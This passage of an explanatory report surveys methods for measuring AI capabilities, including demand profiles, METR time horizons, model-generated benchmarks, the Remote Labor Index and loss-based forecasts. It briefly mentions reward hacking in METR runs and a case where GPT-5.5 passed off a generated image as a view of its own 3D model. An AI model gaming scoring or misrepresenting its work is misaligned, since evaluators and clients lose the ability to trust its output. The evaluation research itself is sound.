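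| Information given to the assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 demands and unguessability | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| The six most useful of these | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

The full set of ratings did best in every test, but its lead over a single difficulty rating shrank from 0.109 on familiar tasks to 0.048 on new benchmarks. One possible reason is that the ratings help an assessor identify which benchmark an item comes from. An item with high demands for chemistry and an unusual format probably belongs to a particular chemistry benchmark, and the assessor has already learned from the model's results on it. This helps it predict results on other items from that benchmark, but not on items from a new one.

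*Calibration* is how closely predicted chances of success match actual success rates. With perfect calibration, a model succeeds on 70% of the items given a 70% chance. Calibration was nearly perfect on familiar tasks, and the average gap was 2.4 percentage points on new tasks and 3.8 on new benchmarks. These gaps are small enough for a fair estimate of how many items in a new set a model will get right, even when the assessor is much less able to predict which ones.

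Zhou and colleagues also built two predictors that work from the text of the item. One used word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as lists of numbers, and the other was a Llama model fine-tuned to predict success. Both were noticeably worse calibrated than the demand-based predictor on familiar tasks. The fine-tuned predictor gave GPT-4o at least a 90% chance of success on half of all items, while the demand-based one was that confident on only 35%. The demand-based predictor was only slightly better than the fine-tuned one at ranking unfamiliar items. However, people can read the reasons for its predictions, and once the ratings exist, it trains in four seconds on a laptop, whereas one fine-tuning run took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

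Microsoft reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks (0.881), which is not the share of correct predictions. GPT-4o's AUROC was lower on unfamiliar material. In a version of the experiment that used another model's ratings, it was 0.849 on new tasks and 0.802 on new benchmarks.

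For o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, the AUROC on new benchmarks in that version was only 0.673. It answered 84% of the items correctly, so a larger share of its few failures may come from faulty questions or chance, which no rating of demands can predict. Leading models are now much stronger than o1, so their failures on items like these would probably be even harder to predict.

### Who chose the dimensions, and who rated them

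ADeLe's 18 dimensions come from research on human, animal and machine abilities, and a different group might have chosen others. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that every such list reflects a culture, and they defend theirs by its predictions. Two other classification schemes, one of them Bloom's taxonomy of educational goals, reached an AUROC of only 0.659 on familiar tasks, so the choice of list clearly matters. But merging the 18 dimensions into 11 broader ones lowered the AUROC by no more than about 0.014 in any of the three tests. The results therefore support the list's general coverage more than the exact boundaries between dimensions. They don't cover abilities the list omits, such as using tools or interpreting images, because all the items are text questions.

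The profiles also have a more technical problem with items that mix demands. Suppose an item has a demand of 4 for mathematics and 3 for physics, and a model that is excellent at mathematics fails it because it knows no physics. The failure lowers the model's score for mathematics and leaves its score for physics unchanged. Zhou and colleagues recognise that profiles become less reliable as items mix demands more. The assessors avoid this problem because they use all of an item's ratings at once.

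GPT-4o both rated the difficulty of the test items and was one of the 15 models tested, which creates a possible circularity. If it misjudged the same items that it failed, its ratings could be misleading even if they agreed with human ratings on average. Zhou and colleagues found almost no correlation between GPT-4o's disagreements with the human consensus and its own failures. The average correlation was −0.06, although the figures for single dimensions, each based on a small sample, ranged from −0.35 to 0.38.

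They also repeated the ratings with other models. DeepSeek-V3's ratings supported almost equally good predictions, with AUROCs of 0.835, 0.809 and 0.739 in the three tests, while the ratings of a much smaller Llama model were somewhat worse. The result therefore doesn't depend on GPT-4o. Individual ratings can still be badly wrong. For example, on a basic question about the results of fertilisation, the human consensus rating for applied science was 0, but GPT-4o gave it a 4. Language models might also share a blind spot, which only the human check could reveal.

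### Human completion time

ADeLe's volume rating is an estimate of how long an item would take a person. METR's entire scale is human completion time, which it measures in most cases and estimates where it has no reliable measurements. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so 1 hour and 4 hours give a length of 2 hours.

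Each model then attempts every task six times with access to tools. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the last step is to fit a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the task's length. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

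The curve has a simple form in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For a task of length $t$ and a model with horizon $h$,

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{b},$$

where $b$ is the steepness of the curve. Suppose a model solves 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of 4-hour tasks. The odds fall from 4 to 1/4 while the length doubles four times, so each doubling halves the odds and $b=1$. The odds are even at 1 hour, which is the model's 50% horizon. It has a 33% chance on a 2-hour task and an 11% chance on an 8-hour one. Its 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

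A one-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, not the time the model spends on it. METR notes that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long task in METR's sense is one like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes the next problem. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because many people or many copies of a model could divide them up.

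### Ceilings on both scales

Time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January 2026 the longest was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

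The interval is so wide because the model solved most of the tasks. If a model solves half of the 4-hour tasks and a tenth of the 16-hour ones, the data on both sides determine where its curve crosses 50%. If it solves 80% of the 8-hour tasks and there are few longer ones, the crossing point depends on how steeply the curve is assumed to fall. The horizon would then be 58 hours with $b=0.7$, 32 hours with $b=1$ and 23 hours with $b=1.3$.

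Long tasks are scarce. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This reduced the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But none of the tasks is over 30 hours long, and Cotra points out that the lengths of long tasks are more often guesses than those of short tasks. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Developers have since released stronger models. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, described the abilities relevant to AI research and development as increasingly hard to measure.

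METR responds by adding longer tasks, and the January enlargement shows that this works, but it is slow and expensive. Timing three people on each of 40 new 30-hour tasks would take 3,600 hours of expert work if every attempt succeeded, and models may master the tasks before the tasks are ready to use. The estimates still provide useful lower limits. Opus 4.6's horizon was very probably above five hours, which is enough to show that it could often do half a day's programming. But an upper limit of 66 hours is of little use for ruling out a dangerous ability.

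ADeLe has a similar difficulty. Its source benchmarks contain nothing above level 5, yet the strongest of the 15 models have abilities well above 5 on some dimensions. Those scores come from extending the fitted curve beyond the hardest items. A logistic curve that passes through 95% at level 3 and 90% at level 5 reaches 50% at level 10.9. If the success rate at level 5 were 85%, the curve would reach 50% at level 7.9, so a difference of 5 percentage points changes the ability score by about three levels. Zhou and colleagues reduce this sensitivity by assuming that success falls to zero at level 20, but the scores then depend on that assumption.

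They reply that the scale itself has no upper end, since they can write rubrics for level 6 and beyond and rate harder items as these appear. This is an advantage over a percentage score, which stops at 100, but it doesn't help measure a strong model until someone has collected the harder items. Some levels below the ceiling also have few items. One point on the curve for understanding other minds is based on 13 items, while one on the curve for applied science is based on 4,140.

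### Whether human time measures difficulty for a machine

A task can take a person a long time for reasons that hardly affect a computer, such as typing or looking things up. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested how closely human completion time matches difficulty for AI, using the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. Fithian used a flexible curve and item response theory to estimate the relationship from the data, rather than assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

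Difficulty for AI rose roughly steadily with human completion time over most of the range, making human time a good guide to difficulty there, but it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in horizons may have come from models crossing this flat stretch. Horizons based on the flexible curve also predicted results left out of the fit better.

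The choice of curve also affects single estimates. METR (2026) found that its logistic curve is very sensitive to how models perform on the easiest tasks. For recent models, other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Task selection often adds uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction.

The human times are uncertain, but METR's calculation treats them as exact and leaves out failed attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, found that allowing for uncertainty in the times widened the intervals by 14%, and that including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all horizons alike leaves their growth rate unchanged. The trend is therefore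 more trustworthy than any single horizon. It could still be distorted if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

Even a perfectly measured horizon would not fully explain which individual tasks a model can do. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length separates the tasks it can do from those it can't, and a profile of demands like ADeLe's might help identify it. Zhou and colleagues tested their ratings only on questions with text answers, so it is unknown whether the ratings would work for long software tasks.

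METR also says that its tasks are tidier than most work. They come with full instructions and automatic scoring, and the people who attempt them are new to the project, so a two-hour task is like two hours' work for a new contractor and might take an experienced employee much less time. Models did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores. Horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, but from very different starting points, and METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A two-hour horizon in software is therefore a poor basis for predicting how a model will handle two hours of legal or medical work.

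## New tasks generated by models or drawn from real work

METR's tasks come mostly from software and related fields, and both METR and ADeLe ran short of hard items as models improved. Fixed tests tend to have these problems because they reuse one sample of items from a task family for years. An evaluator can instead keep the procedure that produces the items and draw new ones for each test. The tested model can't have memorised the new items, and the evaluator can produce more wherever the results are unclear. The result then depends heavily on the procedure, which may be a language model that writes problems, a program that fills in templates, or a way of collecting paid work that people have already done.

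### Estimating scores across a domain

Active learning for Capability Evaluation (ACE), a framework from 2025, uses a language model to write the test. Its developers tried it on mathematics. They asked OpenAI's o4-mini to divide the subject into broad areas, such as algebra and number theory, and then to list narrower skills in each, called capabilities, such as factorising polynomials. For each capability, o4-mini wrote a short program containing example problems, instructions for the tested model and a marking rule. It then wrote more problems, solved them and checked each solution in a separate pass. The developers dropped the problems whose solutions failed the check.

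One version of the resulting benchmark has 78 capabilities in 10 areas and 8,529 problems, about 109 per capability. A larger version has 433 capabilities and 11,800 problems, and covers 94% of the mathematical skills defined on Wikipedia. Wikipedia's list is a useful check because the generator did not write it, but language models usually train on Wikipedia and may reproduce its divisions.

Testing a model on every capability is expensive, so ACE tests some and estimates the rest. A text encoder converts each capability's name, area and description into 512 numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar numbers. A second step reduces these to two numbers, which serve as the capability's coordinates on a map. ACE then estimates the model's score at each point on the map using a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that assumes nearby points have similar values.

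Suppose a model's average score is 75%, it scores 50% on one capability, and the method assumes a correlation of 0.8 between that capability and its neighbour. The method then estimates the neighbour's score as $75-0.8\times25=55\%$. It also updates its uncertainty about that score, reducing the variance by $0.8^2$, or 64%, if the measured score contains no noise.

*Active learning* uses these uncertainties to choose where to test next. ACE's preferred rule picks the capability whose result should most reduce the total variance across the map. Suppose five capabilities lie close together, with a correlation of 0.8 between each pair, and a sixth lies far away. Each starts with a variance of 1. Testing the sixth removes 1 unit of variance, while testing one of the five removes $1+4\times0.64=3.56$ units, so the rule picks one of the five first. It then picks the sixth, because testing another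 of the five would remove only about 0.57 units.

The developers compared this rule with a simpler one that always tests the most uncertain capability. They used o3-mini's scores on the 78 capabilities, making half available for testing and holding back the other half to check the predictions. Both rules reduced the prediction error at a similar pace, but the preferred rule reduced the method's own estimate of its uncertainty faster.

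ACE's main result is that testing fewer than half of the capabilities comes within 0.01 of exhaustive evaluation, measured by root mean squared error, an average error that gives large misses extra weight. Scores run from 0 to 1. The result most plausibly means that stopping early loses little accuracy, not that ACE can predict any untested capability to within a percentage point, since even a direct test on 109 problems has a standard error of about 4 percentage points when the score is 80%.

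The map is also based on descriptions of capabilities, which may not reflect how hard those capabilities are for a model. Within algebra, o3-mini scored 96% on symmetric polynomials and 57% on complex algebra. If neighbouring capabilities often differ this much, testing one will reveal little about the other. Active learning only chose among capabilities that o4-mini had already written, and the developers leave generating new ones during testing to future work.

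### Errors in the answer key

To check the generated solutions, ACE's developers worked through 180 problems by hand, 15 from each of 12 capabilities. The generated solution was right for 172 of them. The automatic check accepted 158 of these and wrongly rejected the other 14. It also rejected 7 of the 8 wrong solutions, so one of the 159 accepted solutions was wrong.

Some of the published scores are hard to square with marking that good everywhere. These are percentages for four of the tested models:

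| Capability | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3-mini | o1-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract algebra | 91 | 97 | 9 | 87 |
| Symmetric polynomials | 90 | 96 | 1 | 48 |
| Exponential and logarithmic equations | 45 | 50 | 19 | 28 |
| Stirling numbers of the second kind | 2 | 17 | 11 | 1 |
| Natural deduction proofs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Three of the four models did far worse on exponential and logarithmic equations, a school topic, than on abstract algebra, which is taught at university. Stirling numbers of the second kind count the ways to divide a set into groups and can be computed with a simple recurrence. Neither topic was among the 12 that the developers checked by hand.

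The 9% for o1-mini in abstract algebra is probably due to a formatting problem rather than a weakness in algebra. The same model scored 95% on Chinese remainder problems, higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o3-mini, and the developers mention that their program could not read answers longer than one line. The perfect scores for proofs suggest that the problems were very easy or the marking was lenient. None of this proves that the answer key was wrong.

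The same doubt applies to ACE's comparison with MATH, a set of competition problems written by people. On the same seven topics, o3-mini averaged 97% on MATH and 89% on the generated problems, where its scores also varied more from topic to topic. The developers take this as a sign that their problems cover a wider range of difficulty. But wrong reference answers would also lower the scores on the generated problems, and contamination could have raised the MATH scores.

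### Searching for surprising abilities and failures

ACE estimates scores across a domain chosen in advance. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a search for abilities and failures that nobody thought to test. One model, the *scientist*, invents tasks for another, the *subject*, which can be a copy of the same model.

The search starts from an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round, the scientist receives a random selection from the archive and writes a new task as a program, with instructions and a scoring rule. It checks how easily the subject solves the task and adjusts the difficulty. It then compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new". The subject attempts each surviving task several times. Consistent success counts as a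 discovered capability and consistent failure as a failure mode.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 clusters, from puzzles and code to legal interpretation, at about 10 cents each. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in sequence. When asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and change "dog" to "cat", it failed to replace "dog".

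Lu and colleagues also present one case as surprisingly good spatial reasoning, but it looks like a mistake by the scientist. The task asks for the solid that matches three flat views. The front view is 7 units high, with a triangle 3 units high on top of a square with sides of 4 units, but the side view is only 5 units high. GPT-4o answered that the object was a pyramid 3 units high, then that its total height was 5 units. Anyone relying on this method would need to read the tasks behind its most striking findings.

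A survey of human participants gave more reassuring results for the average task. Participants judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic marking agreed with theirs at an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement on which answers were correct, and it marked slightly too many answers correct. Agreement fell on the tasks that participants rated as very difficult, where a scientist model is most likely to lack the ability required, though the participants may have lacked it too.

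About 20% of proposals still passed the novelty filter after 5,000 rounds, so the search had not exhausted what GPT-4o can do, at least with GPT-4o judging novelty. The scientist adjusts the difficulty and discards tasks that resemble earlier ones, so the share of tasks the subject solves does not estimate its success rate on any task family. The search can show that a failure exists, but a separate study is needed to measure how common it is.

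Later work has begun to test how well models write benchmarks. *BenchBench* (2026) had models design benchmarks in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Filtering removed about one in nine of the 16,669 distinct items they wrote as unusable, leaving 14,893. A judge had to mark about 22% of the responses to the remaining items against a rubric because no program could check them.

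### Programs that write fresh variants

A conventional program can write new problems with far fewer errors if the way it builds each problem determines the answer. *ArgGYM* (2026) generates problems in defeasible reasoning, where a conclusion holds unless an exception defeats it. For example, a bird can fly unless it is a penguin. A program also computes the correct answers, so neither the problems nor the marking depends on a language model's ability to reason.

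*ArgGYM* tested 18 models on the same 1,440 problems, and it can score unlimited fresh problems by the same rules. This makes it possible to check whether a model has memorised the fixed problems. If a model scored 80% on those and 70% on 1,440 fresh ones from the same program with the same settings, the gap would be too large to be due to chance, and the fresh problems couldn't be harder on average.

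*GSM-SEM* (2026) takes existing school mathematics problems, including those in GSM8K, and rewrites the story while keeping the calculation and the answer. Each run produces different variants. All 14 models tested did worse on the variants than on the originals, and the drop was larger when the originals were already altered versions of GSM8K problems. The drop could be due to memorisation or to rewritten stories being harder to follow, since the method is designed to keep the difficulty similar but can't guarantee it. A model that had memorised only the final number could still get a variant right, because the answer doesn't change.

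The tradeoff for this reliability is a narrow range of tasks. *ARC-GEN* (2025) generates new examples of the ARC-AGI puzzles and aims to stay as close as possible to the originals, so even a large number of them will not show how a model handles other kinds of puzzle. A model may also have practised the type of task, even if the individual problems are new. *ArgGYM* used its generator to train a model, and any developer could do the same. A high score on new problems might then only show practice at one format.

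### Buying real projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, sampled work that people had already been paid to do. They began with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and excluded 21 that did not suit a standardised test. They advertised in each of the other 43 and hired 358 freelancers, who sold them examples of past work. Most of the final projects came from these freelancers. After several rounds of review, the index had 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, video animation and data analysis.

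Each project consists of the client's brief, any files needed for the work, and the finished product that the professional delivered. The professionals reported spending a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours on each project. An AI agent gets the brief and files and has to deliver its own finished product. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as work at least as good as the professional's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects in which the agent's work passes at least two of three evaluations.

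Manus, the best agent at the launch in October 2025, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Many failures were ones that no written question would reveal, such as corrupted files or an 8-second video where the client wanted 8 minutes.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but almost every product failed, and two people who each approved a random 3% of the products would also agree about 94% of the time. The checks on individual verdicts are better evidence that the evaluations were reliable. Mazeika and colleagues re-examined every success, and they found no wrongly rejected products in a random sample of 50 projects. By the rule of three, up to about 6% of rejections could still be mistaken, so the true launch score could have been several points higher.

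Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Part of the rise came from better elicitation. At launch, the average attempt cost $2.34, and one of the agent set-ups had a default time limit of one hour. The newer agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent criticised the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out.

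In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for that model, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the margin of error around 41.3% is about 6 points, so the lead is far too large to be due to chance in the choice of projects.

Human judges make these scores expensive. The Center for AI Safety, which created the index with the company Scale AI, tried to replace them with an AI agent that opens the files and inspects the work. It adjusted the agent's standard until the pass rate for four earlier models matched the human one, about 3%. On two newer models, the agent was much too generous:

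| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a realistic bathroom picture from an image generator instead of a view of its own crude 3D model. A judge can only notice this by opening the 3D file, and current agents are bad at using 3D software. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. A judge calibrated on weak work can therefore help rank new models, but the pass rates it gives them may be badly wrong.

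### What work the projects represent

Mazeika and colleagues' *sampling frame*, the list from which a sample is drawn, consists of finished freelance projects that one person can do alone at a computer and that freelancers were willing to resell, for an average of $41 each. They left out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team, most legal work, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects.

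These exclusions push the score in different directions. If writing had made up a tenth of the projects and AI had completed 80% of those, the launch score would have been about 10% instead of 2.5%. Including projects that required teamwork or negotiation with clients might have lowered it. Nobody can calculate the net effect, because no agent attempted the excluded projects.

The projects were collected by category, so their mix does not match the mix of work that clients buy. Counting projects equally also gives a $50 logo the same weight as a $10,000 building design. The 2.5% of projects that Manus completed made up 1.2% of the total value. Fable 5.2's 41.3% is therefore the share of projects in this collection that it can complete, not the share of remote work that AI can take over.

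The Center for AI Safety also found that success on the index did not fall as human completion time rose, contrary to METR's assumption that longer tasks are harder. The models could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some coding jobs that take people a long time. METR's relationship between time and difficulty may hold mainly for the software tasks it uses.

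OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services is shifting as AI use grows, and that projects involving AI have larger budgets. If clients stop paying for the work that AI does well, the index's old projects will increasingly overstate how much of the current market AI can handle. The index is a fixed benchmark in this respect, and someone would have to buy new projects regularly to keep it representative.

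The same models can score very differently on different sets of tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) collected tasks that staff at Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the marking criteria on average, although both scored around 20% on the Remote Labor Index. Much of the gap probably arises because the Epoch tasks gave partial credit. Mazeika and colleagues had rejected detailed criteria for the Remote Labor Index projects, because a product could meet them and still fall short of professional standards. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested whether the work met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, and all six models fell short.

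### Tasks that the generator leaves out

Importance weighting can correct a sample that contains too much of one kind of task, but not one that lacks a kind altogether. When a language model writes the tasks, the missing kinds are likely to include those it can't do. Suppose 30% of the problems it writes on some topic are too hard for it, and a perfect check removes them because its solutions are wrong. An equally able model will score 100% on the rest, and so will a much stronger one. The test can still show where weaker models fail, so it is more useful for comparing them than for finding the limits of the best model.

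An imperfect check creates a subtler bias, in favour of models that share the problem writer's mistakes. If 10% of the reference answers are wrong, a flawless model will score 90%, while a model that makes the same mistakes as the writer will score 100%. Models from the same developer may well share mistakes. The ACE paper suggests using a panel of different models to write and verify problems, and combining their verdicts with statistical methods such as item response theory. This helps if the models err independently. Three checkers that are each wrong 4% of the time would then produce a wrong majority in about 0.5% of cases, but if they all learned an error from the same web pages, the majority verdict will contain that error.

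Some problems are easier to write than to solve, and these can test a model beyond the writer's own ability. A program can multiply two large primes to create a factoring problem, or insert a bug into working software for a model to find. Tasks drawn from real work can also be too hard for any model, since the solutions come from professionals. Both approaches are limited to tasks with a known answer or an existing market. Freelancers do not openly sell help with chemical weapons, for instance, so a regulator worried about that ability has to commission tasks from experts.

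## Training compute and prediction error on text as measures of general ability

Writing tasks, buying them and checking the answers all cost money. Ordinary text avoids these costs because the correct answer to each prediction is the next word in the document. Language models are first trained to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, a stage called *pretraining*. The *loss* measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

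### What loss measures

At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm and averages the results. Suppose two models both give "like" a probability of 0.5, but model A gives "chocolate" 0.1 and model B gives it 0.4. Their losses on these two tokens are

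$$\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad &\tfrac12(-\ln 0.5-\ln 0.1)=\tfrac12(0.69+2.30)\approx 1.50\\
\text{B:}\quad &\tfrac12(-\ln 0.5-\ln 0.4)=\tfrac12(0.69+0.92)\approx 0.80
\end{aligned}$$

A lower loss means that the model assigned a higher probability to the text. The loss is also called *log-perplexity*, because *perplexity* is $e$ raised to the power of the loss.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes loss, a model's prediction error on text, as a common measure of progress for all developers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from training a very good compressor. Prediction and compression are equivalent, because a file format can give short codes to the tokens that a model expects. Anything that helps predict text can lower the loss, including grammar, facts about chemistry and the ability to follow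 a calculation. Loss therefore averages over an extremely broad range of tasks, weighting each kind of text by how often it appears in the test set.

The Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) gives more of Pachocki's reasons: loss does not saturate as easily as a benchmark, it may give early warning of abilities that no test yet covers, and developers can measure it before the later stages of training.

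### From compute to loss to task scores

Loss is also unusually easy to forecast. *Scaling laws* relate it to the number of parameters in a model, $N$, and the number of tokens in its training data, $D$. A common form is

$$\text{loss}=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Developers fit the other constants to small training runs and use the formula to predict the loss of a large one. Training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), is roughly proportional to $N\times D$, so the formula also shows how low a loss a given amount of compute can buy.

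Predicting success on a task takes a further inference, which is less reliable. If a task takes 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the task 12% of the time. At 95% per step it will succeed 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. A small, steady improvement in predicting text can therefore look like a sudden new ability.

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested a two-step prediction method on models of 36 sizes from 11 architectures. The researchers used scaling laws to estimate each model's loss, then fitted S-shaped curves relating loss to benchmark scores. They left the models with the lowest losses out of the fit and tried to predict their scores. When they extrapolated across a tenfold increase in compute, their predictions of overall scores on large benchmarks were off by an average of 6 percentage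 points. The method needed some models that scored above the level of guessing, because it is hard to tell from scores near that level where a curve will start to rise.

Single tasks were harder to predict. The error was below 10% for more than half of them but much larger for some, particularly multiple-choice tasks. One reason is that loss depends only on the probability of the right answer. If a model gives the right option 30% and divides the rest equally among three wrong ones, it will choose correctly. If it still gives the right option 30% but gives one of the wrong options 40%, it will choose wrongly with the same loss.

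The apparent accuracy of such forecasts also depends on which results the researchers hold out for testing. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, collected 56,143 results from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, covering 51 models in six families. They trained predictors to estimate each score from the model's family, its number of parameters, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt. When they held out results at random, the best predictors explained more than 95% of the variance. Random splits make prediction easier because the predictor may have been trained on the same model's score on the same task with a different number of examples. When they held out whole model families on whole tasks, the figure fell to 86%.

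The predictors also did worse on larger models, which are usually the ones people want to forecast. They did well on modified arithmetic, a task known for sudden jumps in performance. Ye and colleagues suspect that the predictors had learned about the jump from the results of other models or from results on prompts with a different number of examples. Such results would not help with a task that no model had yet begun to solve.

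### The best score for a given amount of compute

These forecasts concern models with broadly similar training. Today's models go through extensive *post-training*, the later stages that teach them to follow instructions and solve problems, and two models with the same pretraining compute can score very differently. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the highest score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute. It uses about 5,000 existing results and tests of more than 2,000 further model versions (checkpoints) on six benchmarks.

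For each benchmark, they estimated a *capability boundary*, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute do not exceed. They chose the 98th percentile over the highest score because a single outlier could set the latter. The boundary has the form

$$q(z)=y_0+h\,\sigma(a+bz),$$

where $z$ is the base-10 logarithm of compute, $y_0$ is the floor, $h$ is the distance from floor to ceiling and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The fitting procedure makes an underestimate about 49 times as costly as an equally large overestimate, which pushes the curve up until only about 2% of models lie above it. At $10^{24}$ FLOPs, the estimated boundary is 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark and 42% on GPQA.

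The researchers then checked whether boundaries fitted to one period's models held for the next period's models. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models at or below the old boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This result is weaker than it appears, because the share can never be more than 2 points too high. Even a useless boundary set at a score of 100% for every model would pass.

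The study's other measure penalises boundaries that are too high as well as those that are too low. On this measure, averaged over all six benchmarks, the compute-based curve had a 21% lower error on newer models than a single score used regardless of compute. Compute therefore helps predict the best attainable score, but only to a limited extent. Zhang and colleagues made these comparisons only within ranges of compute that both periods covered, so the results do not show how well the curves predict scores for larger models.

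In mathematics, the boundary kept rising, and newer models exceeded the old boundary more often than intended. Post-training may explain much of this. Models with only pretraining were close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and instruction following.

### Loss and compute at the frontier in 2026

Developers rarely publish the losses of their leading models. In November 2026, Pachocki released OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. By November 2026, the loss had fallen to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the geometric mean of the probability given to the right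 token rose from 37% to 47%.

Most of this improvement is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, which meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

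The slow period before 2026 may explain part of the contrast. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the recent rate is partly due to catching up and may not last. The loss fell by an average of about 0.06 a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, well below the rate since February.

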